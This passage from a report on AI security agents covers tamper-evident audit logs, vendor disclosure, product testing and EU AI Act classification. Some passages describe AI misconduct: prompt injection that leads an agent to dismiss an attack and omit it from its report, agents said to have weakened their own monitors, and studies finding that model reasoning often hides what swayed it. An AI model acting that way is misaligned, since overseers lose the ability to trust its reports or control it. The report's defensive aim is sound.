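Separate fields also make the log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a simulated log and looked for the one relevant policy check. A text search returned 79 matches, while a search of the policy field returned only that check. But they planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, so an investigator with a real incident and a mature log platform might gain less.

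*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable log for financial firms. It records every prompt, search, tool call, model call, finding, human decision, report and refused request. Each entry points to a "Security Context", which is more detailed than the permission field above and lists the user, their role, the tools the agent may use and when the permission expires. Entries for refused requests include the rule that the request would have broken, so an auditor could see an agent trying one approach after another.

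Their design lacks some fields in the model record. The published fields include the model version but not the version of the containment policy. A finding lists recommended actions and whether they are reversible, but has no field for the result or a later reversal, so an investigator would have to match the finding with separate entries for the tool calls. The design allows extra fields, so a company could add the missing ones.

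The design's approval rules are also stricter. An analyst must countersign even reversible containment, so the agent could not isolate laptop 0417 on its own. Containment with side effects needs a named approver and a written justification.

Fatouros and colleagues have not yet tested the design. Their plan would require at least 95% of findings to have entries for the evidence, searches, tool calls, model and confidence. This is a weak test of quality because a filled field may still contain irrelevant evidence. Another planned test is more useful to a buyer because it checks whether someone can find the cause of a failed run from the audit trail in under five minutes.

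### Hash chaining

A complete record is little use if someone can quietly change it. Hash chaining makes many changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. In a chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it. With three records from the laptop case, the chain looks like this, where *H* is the program that calculates the hash:

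| Record | Content | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, endpoint tool raises an alert on laptop 0417 | *h*₁ = *H*(record 1) |
| 2 | 14:03, agent isolates laptop 0417 | *h*₂ = *H*(record 2 + *h*₁) |
| 3 | 15:10, analyst releases laptop 0417 | *h*₃ = *H*(record 3 + *h*₂) |

Suppose someone at the vendor changes "agent" to "analyst" in record 2 to shift the blame. The altered record no longer produces *h*₂, which is part of the calculation for record 3, so the chain breaks there. Deleting record 2 also breaks the chain.

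Record 3 has less protection because nothing follows it. An intruder could change it and calculate a new *h*₃. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, the chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them, but not at the final event. They closed this gap by also storing a combined fingerprint for each batch of 100 events.

A bigger weakness is that anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate all its fingerprints, so the new chain will be consistent. In the same study, no version of the system detected any of the ten alternative histories unless it had an outside copy to compare, in which case it detected them all.

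The company therefore needs to regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a place that the log's keeper can't change. One copy of *h*₃ protects all three records, since altering any of them would produce a different fingerprint. Records written since the last copy are still vulnerable.

Bindschaedler and colleagues put these copies on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events. They argue that this helps when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party to hold the evidence. For internal audits, they think storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. Most companies and their security vendors probably don't need a blockchain, because they can agree in their contract who holds the fingerprints.

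A chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent isolates a second laptop through a route that bypasses the logging software, the three records above will still link correctly. A chain also does not verify that its entries are true, so an attacker who controls the logging machine can add false entries that pass every check.

The best way to find missing events is to compare the audit trail with another system's log. If the endpoint tool lists 41 isolations from the agent's account and the trail contains 40, one is missing. The comparison is much less reliable if the same administrator can edit both logs.

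### Why the agent must not write or hold its own record

An agent's account of its work can be wrong even when no one intends to deceive. If the agent in the university study had also written the log, the web address it invented might have appeared in it as evidence.

An attacker may also be able to influence what the agent reports. Text that persuades an agent to dismiss an attack could also persuade it to leave the attack out of its report. And if the agent has permission to delete log entries, a bad instruction or a mistaken cleanup could destroy the evidence. In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a response to guidance from the US standards institute NIST, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that agents have weakened their own monitors. The executive advises companies to treat an agent's report of its own actions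 as a claim and to look for evidence in the logs of the systems it acted on.

The policy check that decides whether the agent may isolate a machine is a good place to write the audit record. Every request already passes through it, so it can log what the agent requested, what it allowed and what the tool returned. It should send these entries to storage where it can add records but not change them, and where the agent has no account.

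*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) has each AI system or robot in a group sign its messages with its own secret key and cite the earlier messages it acted on, so an investigator can establish who wrote what. Du and Chen point out that ordinary debugging logs do not establish who wrote an entry or whether entries are missing. But signatures do not help if someone steals a key, or if one agent influences another outside the recorded channel, for instance by leaving a file on a shared drive.

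Checking and recording each action takes very little time. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of the calls. For an investigation that needs 20 calls, the total delay is about a sixth of a second.

Besides adding delay, the checking software wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, about one in five investigations with 20 calls would have at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The software also blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but the researchers had selected those attacks, and the result is little evidence of how well it would stop attackers who adapt to it.

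Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source projects to show how unprepared current agents are for an audit. They found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Almost two-thirds involved tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence group. The scan looked for security flaws, so it does not measure how many actions the projects fail to log. The six projects are mostly coding agents and research software, and none is a commercial security product.

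The researchers built all the tools behind these measurements themselves. They have not yet fully audited a working system, so the 8.3 milliseconds shows that this kind of logging is fast, but not that an investigator could reconstruct an incident from the logs.

Reconstructing missing records later works badly. Nian and colleagues tested hidden statistical marks in text that help identify which of several agents wrote it. When they removed the agents' names, the method identified the right agent only 21.5 to 24.5% of the time, and it could not recover a missing approval.

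### Does the agent's reasoning show why it acted?

Many agents give a written explanation with each verdict, and many models write out a longer chain of reasoning first. An agent might explain that it isolated laptop 0417 because a script contacted a server used by criminals. An investigator can check the logs to see whether the script contacted the server, and threat reports to see whether criminals use it. It is much harder to check whether this was why the agent isolated the laptop, since it may have acted on a comment that an analyst left in the ticket.

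*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether models acknowledge such influences. Twelve reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included an answer attributed to a Stanford professor, a statement that the model had given that answer before, and an answer presented as coming from a stolen answer key. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Young had another model judge whether the reasoning in each of these cases acknowledged the hint.

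The reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly better. The type of hint also made a big difference:

| Hint | Share of influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% |

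The hints that models acknowledged least are the most relevant to a SOC. In ordinary work, an agent may be influenced by its own earlier verdict on a similar alert or by an analyst's opinion in a ticket, and its reasoning may never mention either.

The final answers revealed even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, since answers to multiple-choice questions can be very short. Either way, a company that stores only the agent's final explanation may lose information that the reasoning contained.

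These percentages depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. A second method of judging Young's cases gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) notes that a model may mention a hint without accurately reporting what drove its answer, or the reverse. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which used similar hints on three small models, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. So the 30% of cases without an acknowledgement are not all false explanations.

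Poker allows a more precise test of explanations because a program can calculate a reasonable move. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had agents write down their chance of winning, the price of staying in, the rule they were using and their decision. The agents nearly always carried out their stated decision. Their action differed from it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

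However, the agent did not always follow its own rule. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and wrote down a rule that required it to raise, but it only called, citing its hand's "marginal strength". In one run, 13.9% of its decisions contradicted the rule. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut this to 6.8%.

A SOC could use the same method, though the rates from poker may not carry over to security. If the agent has to record its findings, the rule and its decision in separate fields, a program can flag a decision that does not follow from the other two. Separate fields also prevent false alarms about the agent. When Wang's software inferred the decision from free text, the apparent mismatch between words and actions rose to 22–26%, mainly because the text mentioned several possible moves.

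*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) concludes that models' explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It also argues that current faithfulness tests are poorly suited to these explanations, partly because a model can respond differently each time, so a single run is not definitive.

A more direct test is to run the case again without the suspected influence. Suppose the agent isolates the laptop in 19 of 20 runs with the analyst's comment in the ticket, and in 6 of 20 without it. The comment clearly affected the decision, whatever the agent gave as its reason. Du and Chen use this kind of replay to confirm causes, but note that an exact replay needs the same model, settings and environment. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the result is only a statistical estimate, and the vendor has to keep the old version available.

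Researchers and practitioners disagree about whether to store the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their log because it varies between models and raises privacy problems, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. But ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop recommended recording it because conventional monitoring can miss prompt injection.

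Storing the agent's reasoning seems worthwhile where the provider allows it, as long as investigators use it only as a lead. If the reasoning quotes an instruction planted in an email, investigators can examine that email next, but an email may also have influenced the agent without being mentioned. Even without the reasoning, investigators can decide whether the isolation was justified by checking whether the logs available at 14:03 supported it.

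### Retention and privacy

The company has to keep these records for longer than attacks usually stay hidden. Mandiant reports a median of 122 days for espionage, so a company that deleted its records after 90 days would lose the first month of a typical case, which might include the alert that its agent wrongly dismissed. The Mitiga executive gives similar examples involving AI agents, including a fabricated tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days.

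The basic records take up little space, about 512 bytes per event in the prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues. At that size, a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day and 20 events per alert would produce about 37 gigabytes a year. Full prompts and copies of the evidence would take up far more space, and they are also the most sensitive part of the trail. An agent that investigates phishing reads employees' emails, and its records may reveal where people signed in from or which websites they visited. These records could also be valuable to an attacker.

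Fatouros and colleagues reduce this risk by storing links to sensitive evidence instead of copies wherever they can. But a link is useless once the log platform deletes the original. Adding the evidence's fingerprint to the record lets an investigator check a surviving copy, but not recreate a lost one. The company therefore has to keep the evidence for as long as it may need to defend the decision.

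Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can get three keys and read only those events. The company can also make content permanently unreadable by destroying keys, while leaving the chain of fingerprints intact. Destroying an event's key works only if nobody still has the key for its whole batch, which can be used to recreate it. The researchers do not claim that destroying keys satisfies European data protection law.

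### Logs held by a vendor

When a vendor runs the agent, the detailed record usually starts out on the vendor's systems. As the Mitiga executive points out, the customer still has its own logs from sign-in systems, cloud services and other software, which can confirm that an agent isolated a laptop or disabled an account. These logs are much less useful when the agent dismisses an alert, because the customer may see only a closed ticket. Wrongful dismissals are the hardest mistakes to notice, and they are also where the customer depends most on the vendor's records.

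SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists the evidence investigators need after an incident with an agent, including the prompt, the agent's actions, the tools available to it, its configuration at the time, who gave it authority, and where its output went next. The guide advises buyers to choose only products that can export logs, and to send the records to the log platform analysts already use. Analysts may not watch a separate monitoring system.

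The customer should receive these records as the agent works. A vendor that supplies them only on request could change or lose them first, and the customer may lose access when the contract ends. If storing everything is too expensive, the customer can collect the fingerprints continuously and request the full content when needed. The fingerprints would reveal later changes to the records but would not recover content the vendor had deleted.

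Before signing, a buyer can test its access by asking the vendor for the complete records of one isolation and one dismissal from the trial period, then giving them to an analyst who did not work on either case. The analyst should be able to identify the evidence, the searches, the permission and the exact model version without asking the vendor to explain. The model version is especially useful if the vendor also gives notice when it changes the model.

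### Logging standards

No settled standard defines what an AI agent's audit trail must contain. Many developers use OpenTelemetry, a common format for tracing software activity, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that such tools are for debugging and assume a cooperative operator. Amazon's cloud log, CloudTrail, provides fingerprints that reveal changes, but customers still have to trust Amazon as its operator. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, proposes a hash-chained format for agents with optional signatures. The EU's AI Act requires automatic event logs for high-risk systems but does not prescribe hash chaining.

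NIST may eventually fill part of this gap. It held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 to inform new and updated guidelines. According to MeriTalk, the resulting report, NIST IR 8621, includes plans to examine how logging should change for AI. That work could lead NIST to update SP 800-92, its guidance on managing logs, to cover where data came from, changes to models and evidence for investigations. NIST is also considering common methods for tracing what AI systems do.

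These plans have no deadlines, and NIST has not settled their scope. Workshop participants also said that keeping prompts and tool records for investigators conflicts with protecting the sensitive information in them. For now, a buyer has to specify in the contract which fields the vendor must record, how long it must keep them, and in what format it must deliver them.

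## What should a vendor disclose, and who can check it?

An audit trail helps a company judge an agent it already uses, but before buying one, the company depends largely on what the vendor tells it. Vendors' advertised accuracy figures leave out most of what the company needs to know. A vendor should disclose how often its agent makes each kind of mistake, under what conditions and with which model. Outside testers can check some of this. The buyer also needs a trial on its own systems, because the best-known product tests don't report how well an AI agent chooses containment actions.

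### Three accuracy claims

CrowdStrike (2025) advertises that its agent, Charlotte AI Detection Triage, sorts alerts with "over 98% accuracy". Sophos claims that its product raised useful alerts for 100% of the steps in two attacks staged in 2025 by MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation that tests security products every year. Palo Alto Networks claims "100% technique-level detections" in MITRE's previous two rounds, meaning its product identified the specific method behind each step.

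| Question | CrowdStrike, over 98% | Sophos, 100% | Palo Alto Networks, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the vendor count? | Verdicts that matched those of its own analysts | Attack steps that raised a useful alert | Attack steps for which the product named the method |
| How many cases? | Not stated | Two staged attacks | Two yearly rounds |
| What share were attacks? | Not stated | All | All |
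| Who set the correct answer? | CrowdStrike's analysts | MITRE | MITRE |
| Which version? | Not stated | The product as set up for the 2025 test | The product as set up for the 2023 and 2024 tests |
| Did the system advise or act? | It classifies alerts, and can close them if the customer allows it | It raised alerts | It raised alerts |

Only CrowdStrike's figure measures an agent's verdicts. The other two measure detection, which happens before an agent starts work, and an agent could still dismiss every one of those alerts. MITRE carried out the attacks itself, so it knew which activity was malicious. But neither 100% score accounts for false alarms, so a product that raised an alert about everything would score just as well. MITRE's William Booth told CyberScoop that some vendors in the 2024 round had higher false-positive rates than detection rates (*Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations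 put cybersecurity products through rigors*).

Microsoft claims that at least 99% of its automatic containments are correct. This figure covers the actions the system took, but not the attacks it should have contained and didn't, so a system could reach 99% by acting only in the most obvious cases.

The same questions apply to speed claims. In one press release, Field Effect (2026), a managed security provider, reports an 11-minute mean time to detect in MITRE's 2024 test and an 18-second median for its service. Both figures can be true, because a few slow detections raise a mean much more than a median, and a staged attack differs from everyday alerts.

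### Agreement with analysts is not accuracy

CrowdStrike explains in a footnote that its 98% figure is the share of the agent's decisions that match those of the analysts in its managed service. Elsewhere, it calls the figure an "agreement rate", which is a better name.

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, 50 of them real attacks, and its analysts judge every one correctly. An agent that dismissed all 10,000 would agree with them 99.5% of the time and catch nothing. An agent with 98% agreement differs from the analysts on 200 alerts. Those 200 could all be false alarms, or they could include all 50 attacks. CrowdStrike's agent is surely much better than one that dismisses everything, but we can't tell that from the 98% figure alone.

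Analysts also make mistakes, and this measure hides the ones they share with the agent. It counts the agent as correct when both dismiss a real attack, and as wrong when the agent catches an attack that the analysts missed. CrowdStrike trained the agent on millions of the same team's decisions, so it may have learned to repeat some of the team's mistakes. To measure accuracy, a vendor needs cases where it knows the answer some other way, such as staged attacks or incidents that investigators later resolved.

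The agreement rate still has some value for customers who are happy with CrowdStrike's analysts, because it shows that the agent would usually reach the same verdict.

Time saved is not evidence about missed attacks. CrowdStrike says its agent saves more than 40 hours of work a week on average, which it calculates by multiplying the number of alerts by an estimated five minutes each. That implies about 480 alerts a week. The calculation does not account for whether the verdicts were right, so an agent that closed all 480 alerts without examining them would be credited with the same 40 hours. The result also depends heavily on the five-minute estimate. The same 480 alerts would take 600 hours at the 75 minutes per alert reported in Prophet Security's survey, although that figure covers full investigations and not just triage.

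### What to ask for

The most useful thing a vendor can supply is a table of errors for each action the agent may take. This one is invented:

| Action | Cases tested | Real attacks | Attacks missed | Harmless cases treated as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close or escalate a phishing report | 20,000 | 400 | 12 (3%) | 300 (1.5%) |
| Isolate a staff laptop | 5,000 | 100 | 15 (15%) | 10 (0.2%) |
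| Disable an account | 2,000 | 20 | 6 (30%) | 8 (0.4%) |

The agent made 351 mistakes in 27,000 cases, so its vendor could advertise 98.7% accuracy. But it missed six of the 20 account attacks (30%), and eight of the 22 accounts it disabled belonged to people who had done nothing wrong. These errors barely affect the overall figure because most of the cases are phishing reports. The case counts matter too, because with only 20 attacks, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

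The vendor should also list the conditions in which it knows the agent performs poorly. Amazon's agent, for example, was bad at judging alerts about malicious files. A buyer who knows this can send those alerts to a person.

The vendor's error rates apply only to the version it tested, so the customer needs notice before the model changes. The notice should also cover changes to the agent's instructions and detection rules, and include results for the old and new versions on the same cases. The contract can let the customer stop the agent from acting alone until the customer has repeated its own tests. Some changes, such as a rule against a new attack, are too urgent for advance notice, and the vendor should report them immediately afterwards.

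If the vendor licenses its model from another company, the buyer should know which model it is. Ghanem points out that two organisations can have separate technical staff, management and money and still share blind spots because they license the same model. A company might pay a managed provider to check its agent's work without realising that the provider and the agent use the same model.

Addington (2026), in *The AI SOC's Hardest Year*, would also require vendors to disclose reasoning traces, the origins of the training data, and results from red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack the agent. The red-team results are probably the most useful to a buyer, because a model's written reasoning often omits what influenced the model.

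Finally, the vendor should provide a history of wrong containments, attacks its agent dismissed, successful prompt injections and faulty updates. Each entry should explain the cause and what the vendor changed. CrowdStrike's analysis of its 2024 outage is a good model. The history should also include the total number of customers and actions, because ten wrong containments out of 100 are much worse than ten out of 100,000.

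### A trial on the buyer's own systems

Even a full disclosure describes how the agent performed on other companies' data. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports how live company networks held up against attacks simulated by Picus in the first half of 2026. Their defences blocked 69% of the attackers' actions on average, but only 37% once the simulated attacker was inside the network. They stopped Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, 94% of the time when it took passwords from the usual place in memory, but 3% of the time when it read them from the local registry, a Windows settings database.

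Product tests report much higher scores, partly because they usually count whole attacks, while Picus counts single actions. If an intruder needed five actions and the defences had an independent 37% chance of blocking each, they would block at least one about 90% of the time. Real intruders can improve their odds by choosing quiet actions. The defences stopped only about 10% of attempts to map the network, for example.

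In a trial, the agent can classify the company's live alerts for several weeks without permission to act, while testers stage attacks that the vendor doesn't know about. Analysts then review a random sample of the alerts the agent dismissed, without seeing its verdicts. If testers stage 60 attacks and the agent catches them all, its miss rate for similar attacks is probably below 5%. The buyer should choose the attacks, because a vendor would pick ones its agent handles well.

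### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, held by the US defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, provides much fuller evidence about AI working without human help, though on a different task. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, looking for flaws in open-source software and writing patches. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. These totals combine all seven systems, whereas a buyer would normally get one.

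The teams patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 they found. DARPA mistakenly writes that they patched 68% of the flaws they identified, and Ghanem repeats this. Readers can spot the mistake because DARPA published the counts as well as the percentages, which many vendors don't do.

DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one success, which could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a verdict on another tool's report or a bundle of related findings, so it is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws, although that total includes several teams' work on the same flaws.

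Under the scoring described in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a proof earned one or two points and a patch three to six, depending on how quickly the system submitted it. Linking related findings correctly earned up to seven points, and a wrong link could lose as many. Other mistakes carried small penalties. A system that was wrong in half its submissions for a challenge lost only 6% of its points for that challenge.

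Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and the runner-up scored 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to stability, because several systems stopped working partway through. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably brought down two of the leading systems. About 16% of the winner's patches and 21% of the runner-up's were wrong, even though the systems tested them before submission. In separate tests of other patching agents, one patch stopped a crash in an image program but gave some pictures the wrong colours at the edges.

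This success does not carry over to live containment. A system in the competition could prove a flaw by producing an input that crashed the program, but an agent deciding whether to isolate a laptop has no equally clear test. The agent also faces an intruder who may change tactics, while the competition code stayed the same. A wrong isolation stops somebody's work, whereas a wrong patch only lost a team points. A team that was wrong half the time would have lost only 6% of its score, but a company could not accept an agent that was wrong in half its containments.

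### Independent product tests

MITRE's 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. MITRE (2025) says the round emphasized blocking and containing attacks in real time more than before. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* explains that MITRE publishes counts for each attack step but no overall scores, so any percentage is someone else's calculation, usually the vendor's. Months before the test, MITRE names the groups it will imitate, and vendors tune their products to detect them. Vendors may also change settings during the test, as long as MITRE marks the results. A high score may therefore show only that the vendor can set up its product to detect an attack it expects.

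The number of vendors taking part in MITRE's test fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne (2025) all withdrew from the 2025 round, and the last two said they wanted to use their engineers elsewhere. MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, conceded that his team may have made the test too hard. In 2024, two-thirds of participants detected less than half. But Techzine (2025) reports that the average detection rate was almost 100% in 2025, after weaker participants had left. Results this similar don't help a buyer choose between the remaining vendors.

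The testing company AV-Comparatives runs the closest thing to a test of autonomous response, recording whether a product stops an attack automatically or only reports it. In its *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025), all 12 products eventually stopped all 50 attacks, so they differed mainly in how early they did so. Bitdefender's product stopped every attack in the first phase, while the slowest product stopped 74% in that phase.

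AV-Comparatives also estimated the cost of interfering with harmless activity. ESET's product had a slightly better combined score than CrowdStrike's and cost $152 per computer over five years, while CrowdStrike's cost $475. But ESET's estimated total cost was $2,132, compared with $1,245 for CrowdStrike's, largely because it blocked or reported too much.

Vendors that fail a test can remain anonymous. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) names the 11 products that passed but not the three that failed. CrowdStrike and Kaspersky passed in 2025 but are not on the 2026 list, and readers can't tell whether they failed or didn't enter.

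Buyers also need to check how each tester defines its terms. In the test above, "active response" means the product stopped the attack, but in AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), it means only that the product raised an alert, because every product ran in detection-only mode.

SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2026) covers six products, each tested against 100 attacks between April and June. All six won the top award, and none blocked legitimate software. Microsoft's product stopped 98 attacks, but the two it missed were among the 25 targeted attacks, the kind a company has most reason to fear. Even a product that stopped all 25 could miss up to about 14% of similar attacks.

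The participants in these tests also vary from quarter to quarter. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q4 2025 Endpoint Protection* (2025) lists SentinelOne as a participant, but AMTSO's *SE Labs Q1 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) does not.

| Test | Did it cover automatic response? | Named vendors |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE, 2025 | Yes, blocking and containment | Acronis, AhnLab, CrowdStrike, Cyberani, Cybereason, Cynet, ESET, Sophos, Trend Micro, WatchGuard, WithSecure |
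| AV-Comparatives response test, 2025 | Yes, blocking | Bitdefender, Check Point, CrowdStrike, Elastic, ESET, Fortinet, G Data, Kaspersky, Palo Alto Networks, VIPRE; two anonymous |
| AV-Comparatives response test, 2026 | Yes, blocking | Bitdefender, Broadcom, Check Point, Elastic, ESET, Fortinet, G Data, Palo Alto Networks, TrendAI, VIPRE, WithSecure; three anonymous |
| SE Labs, April to June 2026 | Yes, blocking | Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Kaspersky, Microsoft, Sophos, Trellix |

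These tests evaluate the security product as a whole, and the headline results don't separate an AI agent's choices from the rest of the product. Automatic blocking often means stopping a malicious program or web page, a narrower decision than isolating a server after an investigation. A good result is therefore weak evidence for letting the agent disable accounts.

SE Labs may provide better evidence in January 2027, when it expects to publish results from a new test called PIVOT. Poireault reports that PIVOT follows whole attacks and distinguishes products that stop an attacker before serious harm from those that notice the attacker but let the attack continue. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have confirmed they are taking part.

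### What certificates cover

Vendors often answer questions about trust with a certificate or an auditor's report. These documents mostly describe how the vendor manages its business rather than how often its agent makes mistakes.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security, availability and confidentiality. (SOC here stands for System and Organization Controls, not security operations centre.) A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A Type 2 report can be good evidence that the vendor restricts who can change the agent or read customers' logs, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the agent misses. It may also exclude the vendor's suppliers, so the buyer should check whether it covers the company that runs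 the model.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI. To be certified, a vendor has to assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor its systems and correct problems. A vendor whose agent misses a fifth of attacks could still qualify if it follows a sound process for finding and handling such failures.

AIUC-1, a standard specifically for AI agents, comes closer to measuring performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Certification involves a policy review and technical tests, including tests of whether an attacker can manipulate the agent. The manipulation tests are relevant to prompt injection, but an agent could resist manipulation and still dismiss ordinary attacks, so a buyer should ask for the test results behind the certificate.

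### Secrecy and confidential testing

Vendors have some good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers choose their methods, for example by showing that defences stop one way of stealing passwords 94% of the time and another only 3% of the time. Test cases may also contain customers' emails and logs. A vendor that publishes an honest miss rate may lose sales to a rival that advertises only a 100% score.

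These reasons don't justify withholding overall error rates. An attacker learns very little from knowing that an agent misses 15% of attacks on laptops. The vendor can publish these rates and give customers the details of known weaknesses under a confidentiality agreement.

SE Labs, an outside tester, ran its PIVOT pilot privately with vendors including Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Trend Micro. For the main test, it is letting analysts from the research firms Gartner and Forrester examine the evidence before publication, so buyers don't have to rely on SE Labs' interpretation alone.

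A vendor can still misuse a confidential test by sharing good results and withholding bad ones. To prevent this, the buyer can arrange with the vendor and the tester beforehand to receive the full report whatever the outcome. The buyer should also check the licence before running its own trial, because some licences restrict what customers may publish about a product's performance.

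## What do laws and official guidance require?

A vendor can refuse to publish its agent's error rates, but it and its customers still have legal duties. In the EU, the AI Act probably imposes few duties on companies that sell or use an ordinary security agent, because it leaves most cybersecurity software out of its high-risk category. Cybersecurity and data protection laws require more of these companies, and apply whether or not they use AI. In non-binding guidance, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) recommend tighter limits on what an agent may do than any of these laws impose.

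### Is a security agent high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The listed use closest to enterprise security is as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

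Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes most security tools from this category. Components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components", according to the text quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) follow the recital. Under the draft, a safety component must protect directly against physical harm to people or property, and must be used by an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical. The draft's examples of security tools outside the category include AI that helps detect unauthorised access and an AI honeypot (a decoy that attracts intruders) that neutralises threats in real time. The honeypot acts against attackers, so a security tool is not high-risk simply because it can act.

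An agent that isolates laptops in an accounts department is therefore not a safety component. Neither is an agent that could take the order server offline by mistake, because lost orders are not physical harm. Hospitals are not on the infrastructure list, although wrongly isolating a device there could hurt patients.

### Where the exemption is less certain

Suppose a water company lets a cybersecurity agent isolate the servers that control its pumps. Isolating the wrong server could cut off the water supply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, added a rule that AI systems count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety, whatever their purpose. The European Commission gives the example of AI that times a lift's doors. Its purpose may be efficiency, but it could injure someone if it fails.

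Recital 55 suggests that the water company's agent is exempt, but the new rule suggests otherwise and probably carries more weight, because a recital can help a court interpret the law but can't override one of its articles. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page treats cybersecurity monitoring of an electricity grid as outside the high-risk category, but the system in that example only alerts staff and runs separately from the grid's controls. The water company's agent does more than alert staff, and it does not run separately from the water system's controls.

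The Commission's guidelines cannot settle the question. Their first part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), explains that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) says the final version is planned for the end of 2026, so the examples may still change. A company in one of these sectors can avoid most of the uncertainty by giving the agent no permissions on control systems.

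Security AI built into a device is also harder to classify. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier Commission view that such AI could be high-risk in wireless equipment. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) says the 2026 draft guidance on regulated products also treats cybersecurity AI as potentially in scope. The July amendment narrows this route to high-risk status by excluding products that need an outside assessment solely because of risks other than health and safety. That seems to exclude an office router whose only relevant risk is hacking, but perhaps not a security component inside a medical device.

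The AI Act's high-risk list also covers AI that manages workers. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* lists tools that monitor behaviour, assess performance or affect whether someone keeps a job. Some security products look for insider threats by scoring how suspicious each employee's behaviour is. These are much more likely to be high-risk than an agent that checks whether an intruder has stolen an employee's password, because they assess the employee rather than the sign-in. This is especially so if the maker intends managers to use the scores in disciplinary decisions.

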